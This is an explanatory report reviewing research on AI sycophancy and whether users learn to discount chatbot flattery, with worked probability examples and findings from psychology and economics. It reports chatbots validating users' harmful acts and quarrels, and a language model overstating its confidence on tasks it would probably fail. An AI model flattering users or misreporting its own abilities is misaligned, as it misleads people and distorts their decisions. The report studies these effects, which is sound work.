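# Do people learn to discount flattery from AI advisors?

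## What it means to discount flattery from an AI advisor

AI sycophancy is the tendency of AI chatbots to praise their users, agree with them or approve of their conduct when the facts do not warrant it. Early research treated it mostly as a source of factual error, as when a user states something false and the chatbot agrees. It became a public issue in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, after acknowledging that the update was sycophantic (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026, *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*). By then, people were asking chatbots about far more than facts. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites survey evidence that nearly half of American adults under 30 have sought relationship advice from an AI.

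To discount an advisor's words is to give them less weight because of what one knows about the advisor. A manager, for example, will usually discount a compliment from someone hoping for promotion. Whether people who repeatedly hear unearned praise from a chatbot learn to do the same, and whether the models change in response, depends a good deal on what counts as discounting, and it is easy to mistake something else for it.

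### Flattery and sycophancy

In this report, flattery means praise, validation or agreement that the facts do not warrant, and sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to produce it. A chatbot flatters when it calls a student's muddled essay brilliant, or agrees with a user who says Nice is the capital of France. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes an example of unwarranted validation from the study by Cheng and colleagues. Someone asked whether it was all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human answer on Reddit explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had provided no bins.

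Praise is flattery only when it is unwarranted. "This is excellent" is flattery about a bad essay and a fair report about a good one, so nobody can identify flattery from the wording alone. An answer about the capital of France can be checked against a fact, but judging what someone did with their rubbish requires a standard of conduct, which researchers usually take from what most other people think. Cheng and colleagues use the term "social sycophancy" for this broader affirmation of a user's actions, outlook and self-image, and they point out that it can even take the form of disagreement, as when a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies that they did what was right for them.

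Researchers disagree about which chatbot behaviours are sycophantic. Ye and colleagues asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). About 94% considered sycophancy a significant problem, but any two were likely to differ over which behaviours qualified. Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, while deference shown only through tone or tactful silence about faults averaged 0.21, close to neutral. The team also reviewed 70 papers and found that 44 covered models giving way on checkable facts, while 12 covered praise of the user's abilities or character.

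Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, describe human flattery as a strategy for getting something. A chatbot has no promotion to gain, and its sycophancy results from how companies train it. People who normally decide whether to discount a compliment by asking what the speaker wants will therefore learn little from asking this about a chatbot. Du and colleagues add that flattery between people often has an audience, who may ridicule it, while a chatbot's user generally reads it alone.

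### Noticing, thinking less of the advisor, being moved less

Suppose a chatbot tells someone that their business plan is outstanding. They may notice that this is flattery. They may come to think the chatbot is less honest or less competent than they had supposed. And the praise may influence them less, so that their confidence in the plan rises less than if they had taken it at face value. People often confuse these three responses, but only the third neutralises the flattery. Someone can recognise the flattery and think less of the chatbot, yet still become slightly more confident in the plan.

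People can also discount flattery without recognizing it as flattery. Someone whose AI-praised plans keep failing might stop giving the praise any weight.

A small calculation shows how much is at stake. Take a user half of whose drafts are good, and two possible advisors. The honest advisor praises 95% of the good drafts and 20% of the bad ones. (Honest advisors make mistakes too.) The flatterer praises 95% of the good drafts and 90% of the bad ones. Now give each of them 200 drafts, 100 good and 100 bad:

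- The honest advisor praises 95 good drafts and 20 bad ones. Of 115 praised drafts 95 are good, so praise raises the chance that a draft is good from 50% to 83%.
- The flatterer praises 95 good drafts and 90 bad ones. Of 185 praised drafts 95 are good, so praise raises the chance from 50% to only 51%.

A user who mistakes the flatterer for the honest advisor will assign a probability of 83% when the correct probability is 51%. Discounting has to remove this overconfidence, which is about 31 percentage points when calculated from the unrounded figures.

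Discounting only some of the flattery is not enough. If the user grows suspicious and lowers their estimate to 65%, they are still 14 points too confident. The user can also discount too much. If they treat the flatterer's praise as a bad sign and drop to 40%, their estimate is too low, because the flatterer praises good drafts very slightly more often than bad ones.

Even perfect discounting only puts the user back roughly where they started, at 51%, with no better idea of which drafts need work. The flatterer's criticism does not help much either. It covers 5 good drafts and 10 bad ones, so it lowers the chance that a draft is good to 33%, whereas criticism from the honest advisor would lower it to 6%. Discounting protects against false confidence, but it cannot supply the information that an honest advisor would have given. The two advisors also treat good drafts identically, so the user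 can tell the advisors apart only by how they treat bad drafts, and only if the user has some other way to find out that those drafts were bad.

### Measuring influence

Psychologists have a standard way to measure how far advice moves people. In a judge-advisor experiment a participant (the judge) gives a first answer, usually a number, then receives advice, and then gives a final answer. The score is

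weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If someone first estimates the distance between two cities at 800 km, hears 1,000 km from an advisor and settles on 860 km, they have moved 60 km out of a possible 200, so the weight they gave the advice is 0.3. A weight of 0 means that they ignored the advice, 0.5 that they settled halfway between the two estimates, and 1 that they adopted the advice outright. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (Løhre and Halkjelsvik, 2024) cites a meta-analysis that found an average weight of 0.39. In the paper's own data, from contestants on a Norwegian television game show, the average was 0.58.

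If the advice equals the judge's first answer, the score is undefined, because its denominator is zero. Researchers drop such trials. Løhre and Halkjelsvik dropped three out of 147, and Schultze and Chen (2025), in *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations*, dropped four in their first study, or 0.07%. This does no harm when advisors form their estimates independently and match the judge's only by accident. But a sycophantic chatbot routinely agrees, so the same rule would discard the trials of interest. Near-agreement is almost as bad. If the advice had been 801 km, a shift of one kilometre would have earned the maximum score.

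Agreement still influences people, though, by making them more confident in their own answers. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) describes an experiment in which 27 students estimated the distances between 60 pairs of European capitals. The students believed that the advice came from a skilled earlier participant, but a computer generated it by shifting each student's own first estimate by 5% to 75%. When the advice was closest to their estimate, students kept their original number about 80% of the time, giving the advice no weight, yet their confidence rose most. The gain in confidence shrank as the advice moved further away and disappeared by the time the gap reached 35 to 40%. A second experiment, on the calories in food, produced the same pattern.

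These students took the close advice as confirmation, although by the standard formula they mostly ignored it. The confirmation was worthless because the computer, like a crude flatterer, had built the advice from their own answers. The students were not being foolish, since they would have been right to feel surer if a skilled stranger had independently arrived at nearly the same figure. They made the same mistake as the user in the drafts example, who takes a flatterer for an honest advisor.

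Studies of flattery therefore have to measure how confident people are, how extreme their opinions become, or what they do afterwards. The formula still works when the advisor's rating differs from the person's own. For example, if a writer gives their own essay 6 out of 10 and the chatbot gives it 9, the study can measure how far the writer moves toward 9. Studies also need a comparison, either with people who had a different advisor or with the truth, because a rise in confidence is not in itself an error.

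### What one conversation does

The largest body of evidence on the size of the problem comes from a paper by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in March 2026. They put 11,587 questions and statements to 11 models, including GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and several whose weights anyone can download, and counted how often each explicitly endorsed what the user had done or proposed to do. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Of the 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful acts, such as pasting a supervisor's signature onto a document, the models endorsed 47%.

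The researchers also used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The human rate used for comparison is zero only because the researchers selected posts with that verdict, so the 51% rate measures how often the models contradict a settled verdict, not how often they flatter in general. Reddit's verdicts may also be biased, although the result held when paid raters supplied the standard instead. All of these rates describe the generation of models that included GPT-4o.

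Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested what such answers do. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel in which the forum had found them at fault, and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a live chatbot, which was either sycophantic (about as much so as commercial systems) or not. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how far they felt in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair matters. The differences between the flattered and unflattered groups were these:

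| | Imagined quarrel, first experiment | Imagined quarrel, second experiment | Real quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.04 points (62%) | +1.53 points (43%) | +1.04 points (25%) |
| Willingness to repair | −1.45 points (28%) | −1.03 points (21%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The effects are smaller but still present when the quarrel is real, perhaps because people know more about their own quarrels than about one they have only read about. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, which is closer to behaviour than a rating scale. In these messages, 75% of the unflattered group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of the flattered group.

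People also liked the flattering version better. In the first experiment and the live chat, they trusted its competence 6 to 8% more and its integrity 6 to 9% more, and they rated their likelihood of returning with similar questions 13% higher. Participants often described it as "objective" or "fair". Many of them seem to have failed to discount the flattery because they did not notice it.

The second experiment shows that people can think less of an advisor without being less influenced by its flattery. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, though an AI had written every reply. Participants who thought they were reading an AI trusted it less, rated its answer lower and were less inclined to return, but the flattery influenced them just as much.

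That finding is suggestive, but it is weaker evidence about discounting flattery than it appears. The label lowered trust in the advisor generally, whether or not participants noticed any flattery. Also, in the same experiment, flattery had a larger effect on participants who saw the advisor as more objective, so people's opinion of an advisor apparently does bear on how much it influences them, though this may depend on which opinion is measured.

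None of the three experiments included a neutral chatbot, because readers in trials tended to take "neutral" replies as quiet approval. The figures therefore show the difference between a chatbot that approves and one that disapproves, and the criticism may account for some of that difference. A single conversation also cannot show whether anyone learns. Someone who meets this sort of praise for the first time has had no chance to find out how far to trust it, and could respond quite differently by the twentieth conversation. This is why an experiment that followed users for three weeks is so important to the argument.

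Four lines of research lead to different expectations about that twentieth conversation. Research on advice suggests that people learn from experience to give a biased advisor less weight, and would probably do the same with a flattering chatbot. Consumer psychology suggests that flattery still works even on people who see through it. Bayesian modelling, which works out what an ideal reasoner would believe, suggests that even a perfectly rational user who knows the chatbot may be flattering them cannot fully correct for it. Experimental economics suggests that AI flattery, however common or welcome, distorts few of the decisions people actually make.

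## The view that experience teaches people to discount biased advisors

Estate agents, proud grandparents and colleagues who want a favour all praise things more than the facts warrant, and most adults have a rough idea how much of it to believe. On the optimistic view, people will learn to treat a flattering chatbot the same way. They may take its praise at face value at first, but with use they will find out how unreliable it is and give it less weight. Psychologists, consumer researchers and game theorists have all described ways people could learn this. Most of their work predates chatbots and concerns human advisors, so its relevance depends on which of the conditions for learning still hold for chatbot users.

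### How advisors gain and lose a reputation

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, reported four studies of how people use advice. Three measured how much weight people gave to advice when they already had an opinion, and the fourth measured how much people would pay for advice. People gave advice less weight than their own opinion, which Yaniv and Kleinberger call egocentric discounting. People also formed a view of an advisor quickly and then revised it unevenly, which implies that an advisor may lose a good reputation more easily than gain one.

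Egocentric discounting has since become the most consistent finding in the field, according to *Seeking advice*, and it usually makes people's answers less accurate. Suppose two people make unrelated mistakes, and each has an average squared error of 100. The point halfway between their answers has an average squared error of only 50, because the mistakes partly cancel. If people always gave advice the average weight of 0.39 from the meta-analysis mentioned earlier, they would do almost as well, at 52. But they often keep their own answer. Someone who goes halfway 78% of the time and ignores the advice otherwise also has an average weight of 0.39, but their squared error averages 61.

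One explanation for why people favour their own opinions is that they know the reasons for them but can't see the reasons behind anyone else's. Yaniv (2012) describes this account and adds that people give the opinions of others about the same total weight whether they hear two, four or eight. Another explanation is that favouring their own opinions protects people. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* points out that participants in these experiments also live in the real world, where trusting too much can be very harmful. A post on the Cognition and Culture website gives an evolutionary version of this idea, in which people favour their own beliefs because others may try to mislead them.

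Even if egocentric discounting is a defence against being misled, it mostly cannot protect people from flattery, because it only limits how far they move towards advice that differs from their own view. When the advisor agrees with them, they keep their view and become more confident in it, as in the experiment on European capitals. For example, if someone thinks they were right to shout at their brother and a chatbot agrees, there is no disagreement for them to discount.

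People have some protection against flattery when the praise exceeds their own opinion. If a writer gives her essay 6 out of 10 and the chatbot gives it 9, putting a weight of 0.39 on the chatbot's rating moves her only to about 7.2. But she would be just as reluctant to move if the 9 came from an honest and expert editor. Egocentric discounting applies to everyone else's advice, so it doesn't depend on having learned anything about this advisor.

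Reputation gives the optimistic view a better foundation. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reviews several judge-advisor experiments in which people relied more on advisors who had proved more accurate. In some of these, people adapted to the quality of an advisor without being told the right answers, for instance when the advisor's guesses were much less accurate than their own. This is encouraging, since chatbot users often aren't told the right answers either. But without those answers, people can only compare the advice with what they already believe, which strongly favors a flatterer. Jones and colleagues' own experiments with AI assistants suggest that this is a real obstacle, since people learned to tell helpful assistants from unhelpful ones only when they received feedback.

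### Recognising a tactic

People can also learn about flattery in general from salespeople, advertisements, and watching others fall for it, and apply that knowledge to a new advisor. The central idea of *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) is that people develop knowledge about persuaders and use it to cope with attempts to influence them. Earlier theories of persuasion had mostly ignored this knowledge.

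The model distinguishes three kinds of knowledge. Persuasion knowledge covers the tactics, how well they work and whether they are fair. Agent knowledge covers the persuader, including their character, competence and goals. Topic knowledge covers the subject itself. A person who asks a chatbot about an essay might know that chatbots tend to open with a compliment (persuasion knowledge), that companies train them partly on users' ratings (agent knowledge) and what a good essay looks like (topic knowledge). According to Xing's *Notes on Friestad & Wright (1994)*, people rely more on persuasion knowledge when they know little about the topic. That would apply to many chatbot users, who ask because they can't judge the matter themselves.

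The review *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* reports that persuasion knowledge develops with age and exposure to marketing, although even young children have some. Adults keep learning because marketers invent new tactics.

When someone first recognises a tactic, Friestad and Wright expect a "change of meaning", in which the person begins to hear the same words as an attempt to influence. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* gives the example of a restaurant whose page on Yelp, a review site, lacks its hygiene grade. A reader may at first take this for an oversight or a technical fault, but the omission looks sinister once they think about why a restaurant might leave the grade out. In the same way, a user could first take a chatbot's "This is a remarkably mature piece of writing" as a judgement about the writing, and later as something the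 chatbot produces for nearly everyone.

People who learn to distrust one persuader may come to distrust others. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* describes the defensive stereotypes that can result, such as the belief that all advertising is untruthful. A user who has caught one chatbot flattering them might therefore distrust praise from all chatbots, including honest ones.

The evidence gathered since 1994 broadly fits the model. According to *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), a meta-analysis, most studies find that persuasion knowledge makes people resist more and judge marketers' actions less favourably, but the findings vary considerably. In the four studies of *Beyond Skepticism*, for example, drawing on persuasion knowledge could make a message more credible. This is largely compatible with the optimistic view, because a user who understands praise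 well should be able to believe it when it is deserved. But the view also depends on people responding to persuasion once they recognise it. *The Effect of Influencer Image Types on Purchase Intention* calls the recognition of persuasive intent "conceptual" persuasion knowledge and the critical reaction to it "evaluative" persuasion knowledge. Someone could be good at recognising persuasive intent and still react to it with little criticism.

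People also have to remember what they know at the right moment. Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, studied when this happens, using flattery as one of the tactics. They compared people who were busy dealing with a salesperson with onlookers who had attention to spare. They also varied how easily an ulterior motive came to mind. A compliment suggests one more readily before the customer pays than after.

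Customers and onlookers both became suspicious when the salesperson's motive was obvious. When it was less obvious, the busy customers were less likely than the onlookers to suspect anything, and they rated the salesperson as more sincere. Xing explains why in *Notes on Campbell & Kirmani (2000)*. People form a first impression of a friendly salesperson automatically, and correcting it for possible motives comes later and takes some effort. A customer who is trying on a jacket and working out what to say next can spare less effort for this than an onlooker can.

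Someone using a chatbot is usually like the busy customer, because they are thinking about their essay or their quarrel and what to type next. They also often have less reason to be suspicious, since the chatbot isn't visibly selling anything and, as Du and colleagues observed about flattery from AI, there is generally no audience to question it. So Campbell and Kirmani's results, which imply that most people would be good judges of a flattering car dealer, predict rather little suspicion of a chatbot.

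But they also suggest a remedy. Xing notes that when the researchers first got people thinking about persuasive motives by unrelated means, busy customers became more suspicious. General knowledge of persuasion tactics did not have this effect. If the same holds for chatbots, telling users that chatbots often flatter may work less well than explaining why, for example that companies want people to come back and train chatbots to give answers people rate highly. Experiments on warning labels have since tested reminders of this general kind.

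Campbell and Kirmani measured how sincere the salesperson seemed, so their results concern people's opinion of the advisor more directly than the advisor's influence.

### Trust as something an advisor earns

In *A Theory of Credibility*, the economist Sobel (1985) studied how someone decides whether to trust an advisor whose motives are uncertain. In a simple version, the advisor is either a friend, who wants what the decision-maker wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. They meet repeatedly, some decisions matter more than others, and after each decision she finds out whether the advice was true. Promises of honesty can't build trust, because an enemy would make them too, so the advisor can earn it only through a record of reliable advice.

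This gives even an enemy a reason to tell the truth. Suppose a successful lie would gain him 1 on each of three small decisions and 10 on a large one that follows. If he lies about the first decision, she will catch him, and he will lose his chance at the 10. He does better to tell the truth about the three small decisions and then use the trust he has earned to lie about the large one.

How much she should trust him after three truthful answers depends on how an enemy would have behaved. If she starts at even odds and enemies lie half the time on small matters, one truthful answer raises the chance that he is a friend to 67%, a second to 80% and a third to 89%. If enemies never lie on small matters, the chance stays at 50% however many truthful answers she hears, because a friend and an enemy would have given the same answers.

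Optimists can fairly point out that the decision maker in Sobel's game gets accurate advice most of the time, whether her advisor is honest or biased, because a biased advisor fears losing his credibility. Part of this pattern can appear with a chatbot even if it plans nothing. It may answer hundreds of questions about grammar, recipes and spreadsheets correctly, and its user, who can check many of those answers, will reasonably come to trust it. She may then extend that trust to its opinion of her novel or her marriage. The decision maker in Sobel's game would learn the truth about the large decision, if only after the damage, but the chatbot's user may never learn whether its opinion was right.

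*Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) points out that Sobel also assumed the friendly advisor always tells the truth. It contrasts this with a later model by the economist Stephen Morris, in which an honest advisor may hold back the truth at first to avoid looking biased. The same could happen with flattery. If everyone treats praise as a sign of flattery, an honest advisor that cares about its reputation has a reason to find fault with good work.

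*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) applies the same tools to AI. In its model, an AI agent states how confident it is that it can do a task, and the user decides whether to delegate the task or do it herself. Suppose the finished task is worth £100 to her, doing it herself costs £40 of effort, and the agent charges £10 whether it succeeds or fails. Doing it herself leaves her £60 ahead for certain, so she should delegate whenever the agent's chance of success is above 70%. The agent, however, gains its fee every time she delegates, and only the risk to its reputation discourages it from overstating its confidence.

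Arghal and colleagues proved that fully honest reporting cannot be an equilibrium of this game, meaning a state in which neither side would gain by changing its behaviour. If the user believed that the agent was always honest, she would blame any failure on bad luck, since even promising tasks sometimes fail. The agent could then exaggerate without being found out. When the researchers put a language model in the agent's position and gave it its true chances of success, it reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it would probably fail. They calculated that such reporting destroys 68% of what the user could have gained by delegating. Learning to discount the reports would help, but even a perfectly sophisticated user could recover less than a third of that loss, because the reports no longer contained the information she needed.

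The game favours the optimists in one respect, because the user learns how the agent performs only if she delegates. She is therefore more likely to discover an agent's mistakes when it oversells itself than when it undersells itself. Flattery resembles overselling. A writer who hears that her draft is brilliant sends it out and can learn whether the praise was deserved, but one who hears that it is hopeless may put it in a drawer and never discover that the critic was wrong. Experience therefore has a good chance of exposing unearned praise.

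Something similar may explain a result that Harkness (2020) mentions in a review of cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier's book *Not Born Yesterday*. The social scientist Toshio Yamagishi found that the most trusting participants in his experiments were also the best at working out whom to trust. Harkness explains that people learn to judge trustworthiness by trusting others and sometimes suffering for it when they are wrong. But people who are already good at judging others may trust more because it is less risky for them, so the result doesn't prove that they learned from experience.

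*How Gullible Are We?* (Mercier, 2017) makes the broadest case for confidence in people's judgement. It rejects a tradition, running from ancient Greece to some modern social psychology, that portrays humans as strongly gullible. Mercier argues that if humans are reasonably well adapted, they should be wary of what others tell them, since believing every harmful message would leave them worse off. He finds evidence from experimental psychology that people have effective mechanisms for this. On this account, people check a claim against what they already believe and look at the arguments for it. They also consider whether the speaker is well informed, has their interests at heart and will answer for mistakes.

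A reviewer at the website Traditions of Conflict accepts that writers have greatly exaggerated how gullible people are, but doubts that vigilance makes deception rare or unsuccessful. Both points could be true, because people who are good at rejecting lies can still be easy to flatter. False claims often fail the first check because they contradict what a person already believes, but "You were right to be angry" passes easily with someone who is angry. The chatbot also supplies arguments, usually fluent ones, and is well informed about many subjects. The remaining checks, on interests and accountability, should raise doubts, but they require the user to think about the company that trained the chatbot, and the busy customers in Campbell and Kirmani's research were poor at that kind of thinking.

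### What three bad drafts can teach

We can use the two advisors from the earlier example to calculate how fast an attentive user could learn. Both praise 95% of good drafts, but the honest advisor praises 20% of bad ones and the flatterer praises 90%. A writer has one of these advisors and initially thinks each is equally likely.

She sends out a draft that the advisor praised, and it turns out to be bad. A flatterer is 90/20, or 4.5, times as likely as an honest advisor to have praised a bad draft, so the odds that she has the flatterer rise from even to 4.5 to 1, a probability of 82%. Each further failure multiplies the odds by 4.5 again, so after three failures in total they are about 91 to 1, or 99%. If a praised draft turns out to be good, the odds don't change.

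Her trust in the next piece of praise falls at the same time, if half of her drafts are good:

| Praised drafts that turned out bad | Chance that the advisor is the flatterer | Chance that the next praised draft is good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 63% |
| 1 | 82% | 55% |
| 2 | 95% | 52% |
| 3 | 99% | 52% |

If the advisor is a flatterer, the writer should be 51% confident that a praised draft is good, so three failures remove nearly all of her overconfidence. A flatterer praises 45 bad drafts in every 100 she writes, so she would see three failures in about seven drafts. Even if she initially saw only a 1% chance that the advisor was a flatterer, three failures would raise it to 48% and a fourth to 81%. The optimistic view is most convincing here, because learning is quick and lowers the influence of the praise as well as her opinion of the advisor.

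Now suppose she never finds out how the drafts turned out. If she thinks half of her drafts are good, she expects an honest advisor to praise 57.5% of them and a flatterer to praise 92.5%. Praise is therefore about 1.6 times as likely from the flatterer, and three drafts praised in a row raise the chance that her advisor is the flatterer to 81%. She can learn quite well without outcomes because the advisor praises her work more often than she thinks it deserves.

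If she thinks that 90% of her drafts are good, praise is much weaker evidence of flattery, because she expects an honest advisor to praise 87.5% of her drafts and a flatterer to praise 94.5%. Praise is only 1.08 times as likely from a flatterer as from an honest advisor, so three instances in a row raise the chance that her advisor is a flatterer to 56%.

Real outcomes usually fall somewhere between a clear verdict and silence. Suppose that an editor rejects 90% of bad drafts and, being busy and having particular tastes, 30% of good ones. The table shows how likely she should think it that she has the flatterer after three praised drafts:

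| What she learns about the three praised drafts | She thinks half her drafts are good | She thinks 90% are good |
|---|---|---|
| All three were bad | 99% | 99% |
| The editor rejected all three | 93% | 65% |
| Nothing | 81% | 56% |

Both writers learn the same lesson from a clear verdict. When the verdict is unclear, the confident writer reasonably suspects that the editor has made a mistake, so her high opinion of her work also keeps her from discounting the flatterer.

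Long experience with the advisor may not correct this either. Suppose she thinks 90% of her drafts are good, but only half are. A flatterer will praise 92.5% of them, while she expects 87.5% from an honest advisor and 94.5% from a flatterer. She will take the occasional criticism as a sign of honesty, and each one will offset the evidence of flattery from about eleven instances of praise. On average, she would need about 470 drafts to become as sure that the advisor is a flatterer as three known failures would have made her.

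The flattery may also have given her that opinion. A writer who mistook the flatterer for an honest advisor would infer from the share of her drafts it praised that about 97% of them were good. She can't tell from the praise alone whether the advisor is flattering an average writer or honestly assessing a brilliant one.

The optimistic view therefore holds only if users find out clearly enough how their work or decision turned out, or are modest enough to find constant approval surprising. Programmers often get clear feedback, because bad code fails its tests whatever the chatbot said about it, and students get marks. Someone who asks a chatbot whether they were right to stop speaking to their sister may have neither clear feedback nor that modesty. They probably asked because they already felt wronged, and if the sister stays angry, they can take her anger as further proof that they were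 right.

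## The view that flattery works even on people who see through it

Consumer psychologists have reason to doubt the optimistic view that the writer with three failed drafts will stop being influenced by her advisor's praise once she realises it praises nearly everything. A shopper can roll her eyes at a leaflet that compliments her taste and still like the shop a little more. If chatbot flattery works the same way, users could acquire full persuasion knowledge about it and still respond to it.

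### A leaflet from a department store

The best-known evidence is *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010), by Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Participants (55 students in one study, according to HKUST) read a leaflet from a fictional department store that praised their sense of style. The store had never met them and plainly wanted their money. According to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*, participants overwhelmingly recognised the leaflet as flattery with an ulterior motive.

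Chan and Sengupta distinguished explicit attitudes, which are a person's considered opinions, from implicit attitudes, which are automatic reactions the person may not be aware of having. To separate the two in one experiment, they gave some participants only five seconds to answer each question about the store and let others take as long as they liked. HKUST (2010) reports that the hurried group thought far better of the leaflet and of the store's sincerity.

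In another experiment, participants chose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store whose leaflet contained no flattery. Among those who chose immediately, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, close to the 50% expected if people had no preference. Among those who chose three days later, 80% took it.

The automatic reaction was also harder to change. When participants read that the store had high prices and a limited range of clothes, their considered opinion of it fell, but their automatic reaction did not. According to Scientific American, the automatic reaction also better predicted how likely people said they were to shop there or join the store's club.

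Chan and Sengupta explain these findings with the theory of dual attitudes, which holds that a person can have two attitudes to the same thing at once. The American Marketing Association's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals* summarises the work as showing that flattery can subtly affect people even after they have consciously corrected for it. The correction produces a second, cooler opinion but leaves the first warm reaction in place. Right after reading the leaflet, people can easily recall the cooler opinion and act on it. Three days later they find it harder to recall, so they act on the warm reaction instead.

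If the theory is right, that is bad for chatbot users, because they often act on advice some time after getting it. Someone might dismiss a chatbot's praise of their business plan on Monday but feel good about the plan by Thursday.

The experiments measured what people thought of the flatterer and whether they favoured it. Flattery did influence which coupon people chose, but the experiments didn't show that it made them believe in their own good taste. The closest equivalent for a chatbot is a user who keeps returning because the praise is pleasant, which she could do while giving the praise itself no weight.

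The results also have simpler explanations. The hurried participants may have had a single attitude that they hadn't finished correcting, much like the busy customers in Campbell and Kirmani's research. The participants who chose a coupon after three days may have picked a store partly because they remembered it better.

The wider theory of dual attitudes has had trouble too. In a 2006 study, Rydell and colleagues told participants about a person's good behavior while briefly flashing negative words on a screen. Participants said they liked the person, but their scores were negative on the Implicit Association Test, which infers attitudes from how quickly people respond. *Of Two Minds* reports that Heycke and colleagues could not reproduce this result in 2018. The failure doesn't refute Chan and Sengupta's findings, because reading a leaflet openly is very different from barely seeing words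 on a screen, but it makes dual attitudes a less secure explanation of those findings.

### Praise from a computer

Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, tested flattery from computers by having 41 people work with one on a cooperative task. One group received praise that they believed reflected their performance. Another received praise after the researchers had told them that it had nothing to do with their performance. A third received no evaluation.

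The empty praise worked about as well as sincere praise. Compared with the group that received no evaluation, people who knew the praise was empty felt better, liked the computer more and thought they had performed better. The last result matters most here because it concerns people's opinion of their own work. The leaflet experiments have no comparable result.

The 1997 experiment was small, with about 14 people in each group, and used a very simple program that produced stock phrases. Modern chatbots could flatter more effectively because they can praise a particular sentence in someone's essay, which makes the praise easier to believe. But their flattery may also have less effect, because a computer that pays compliments is no longer a novelty.

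Later tests only partly supported this view. *Virtual Bystanders in a Language Lesson* describes a test by Lee in which flattery improved people's overall impression of a computer and their rating of its performance. It also describes a test by Johnson and colleagues in which people reacted to a computer's flattery as they would to a person's, but only if they had a lot of experience with computers. That is some evidence against the idea that familiarity protects people, though experienced users may not have had any practice with computers that flatter.

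In a 2023 experiment reported in *Sincere praise and flattery*, participants received sincere praise, flattery or neither from faces on a screen. They recognised the flattery and rated it less reliable than the sincere praise. It still made them happier than no praise at all, and they preferred the flattering face to one that hadn't praised them. The participants who most sought praise showed the smallest difference in how much they liked the sincere and flattering faces.

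Participants also rated the flattery as more reliable than the feedback in the comparison condition. So they may have discounted it only partly, and it may have worked in part because they believed it.

### Why people are kinder to their own flatterers

Onlookers tend to notice flattery quickly, while the person receiving it is less suspicious. Vonk explains in the encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation* that when an employee flatters the boss, onlookers can see that the employee depends on the boss, so they suspect a motive. The boss is happy to hear the compliment and has little reason to examine it. The employee often doesn't notice the flattery either, so both come away thinking they simply get on well.

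In *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, Gordon (1996) combined the results of many studies of ingratiation, which includes flattery and other ways of trying to be liked. Ingratiation had a small positive effect on how people rated the ingratiator's performance and a significantly larger one on how much they liked the ingratiator. A chatbot's flattery might likewise do more to make users like it than to make them think it competent. The effects also varied with the tactic and with how transparent it seemed, so seeing through flattery must make some difference.

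People could be kinder to their own flatterers for two reasons. They want to think well of themselves, and a compliment is pleasant whether or not it is accurate. They may also believe the compliment. Many people already rate themselves above average, so praise for their driving or taste sounds accurate to them.

These causes affect learning differently. If the writer trusts her chatbot's praise because she believes it is accurate, a few rejected drafts can correct her. But if she responds to the praise because it is pleasant, she may still enjoy it after the rejections have changed her opinion of the chatbot, just as people can cry at a film while knowing exactly how its music is moving them.

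Chan and Sengupta tested the first cause. Before showing participants the leaflet, they asked some to write about a trait they valued in themselves and others to write about something they would like to change. Writing about a valued trait weakened the automatic reaction to the flattery, and writing about a fault strengthened it. If participants had reacted because they believed the flattery, we would expect the opposite, since someone who has just recalled her good points should find a compliment easier to believe.

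The leaflet was a good test of this effect because the store knew nothing about its readers and so couldn't tell them anything about their style. A chatbot that has read someone's essay might be right about it, so its users can respond to praise both because it may be accurate and because it is pleasant to hear. Only some of them will learn much from finding out that the praise was wrong. The results also suggest that people who already feel bad about themselves are the most vulnerable to flattery. Those people may be especially likely to ask a chatbot whether a quarrel was their fault.

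Some of the gap between the onlooker's opinion and the flattered person's may come from the onlooker's envy, so we can't assume that the onlooker is right and that the gap measures the flattered person's mistake. Chan and Sengupta argue in *Observing flattery* that people can react badly at a gut level to praise of someone else, even when it seems sincere, because they compare themselves with the person who received it.

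### Advice from someone with a reason to exaggerate

People also fail to correct for biased advice that contains no compliments, so the wish to think well of oneself can't be the whole explanation. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested for this failure with jars of coins. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the experiment in detail, along with a second one that used houses.

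In the coin experiment, 147 students acted as either advisors or estimators. Each advisor examined a jar of coins closely, knowing that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. An estimator read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and gave an answer. Estimators always earned more for accurate answers. Some advisors also earned more when the estimator's answer was accurate, while others earned more when it was too high. Some of the estimators with these biased advisors saw a note in large bold type, just under the suggestion, that disclosed how the advisor earned money.

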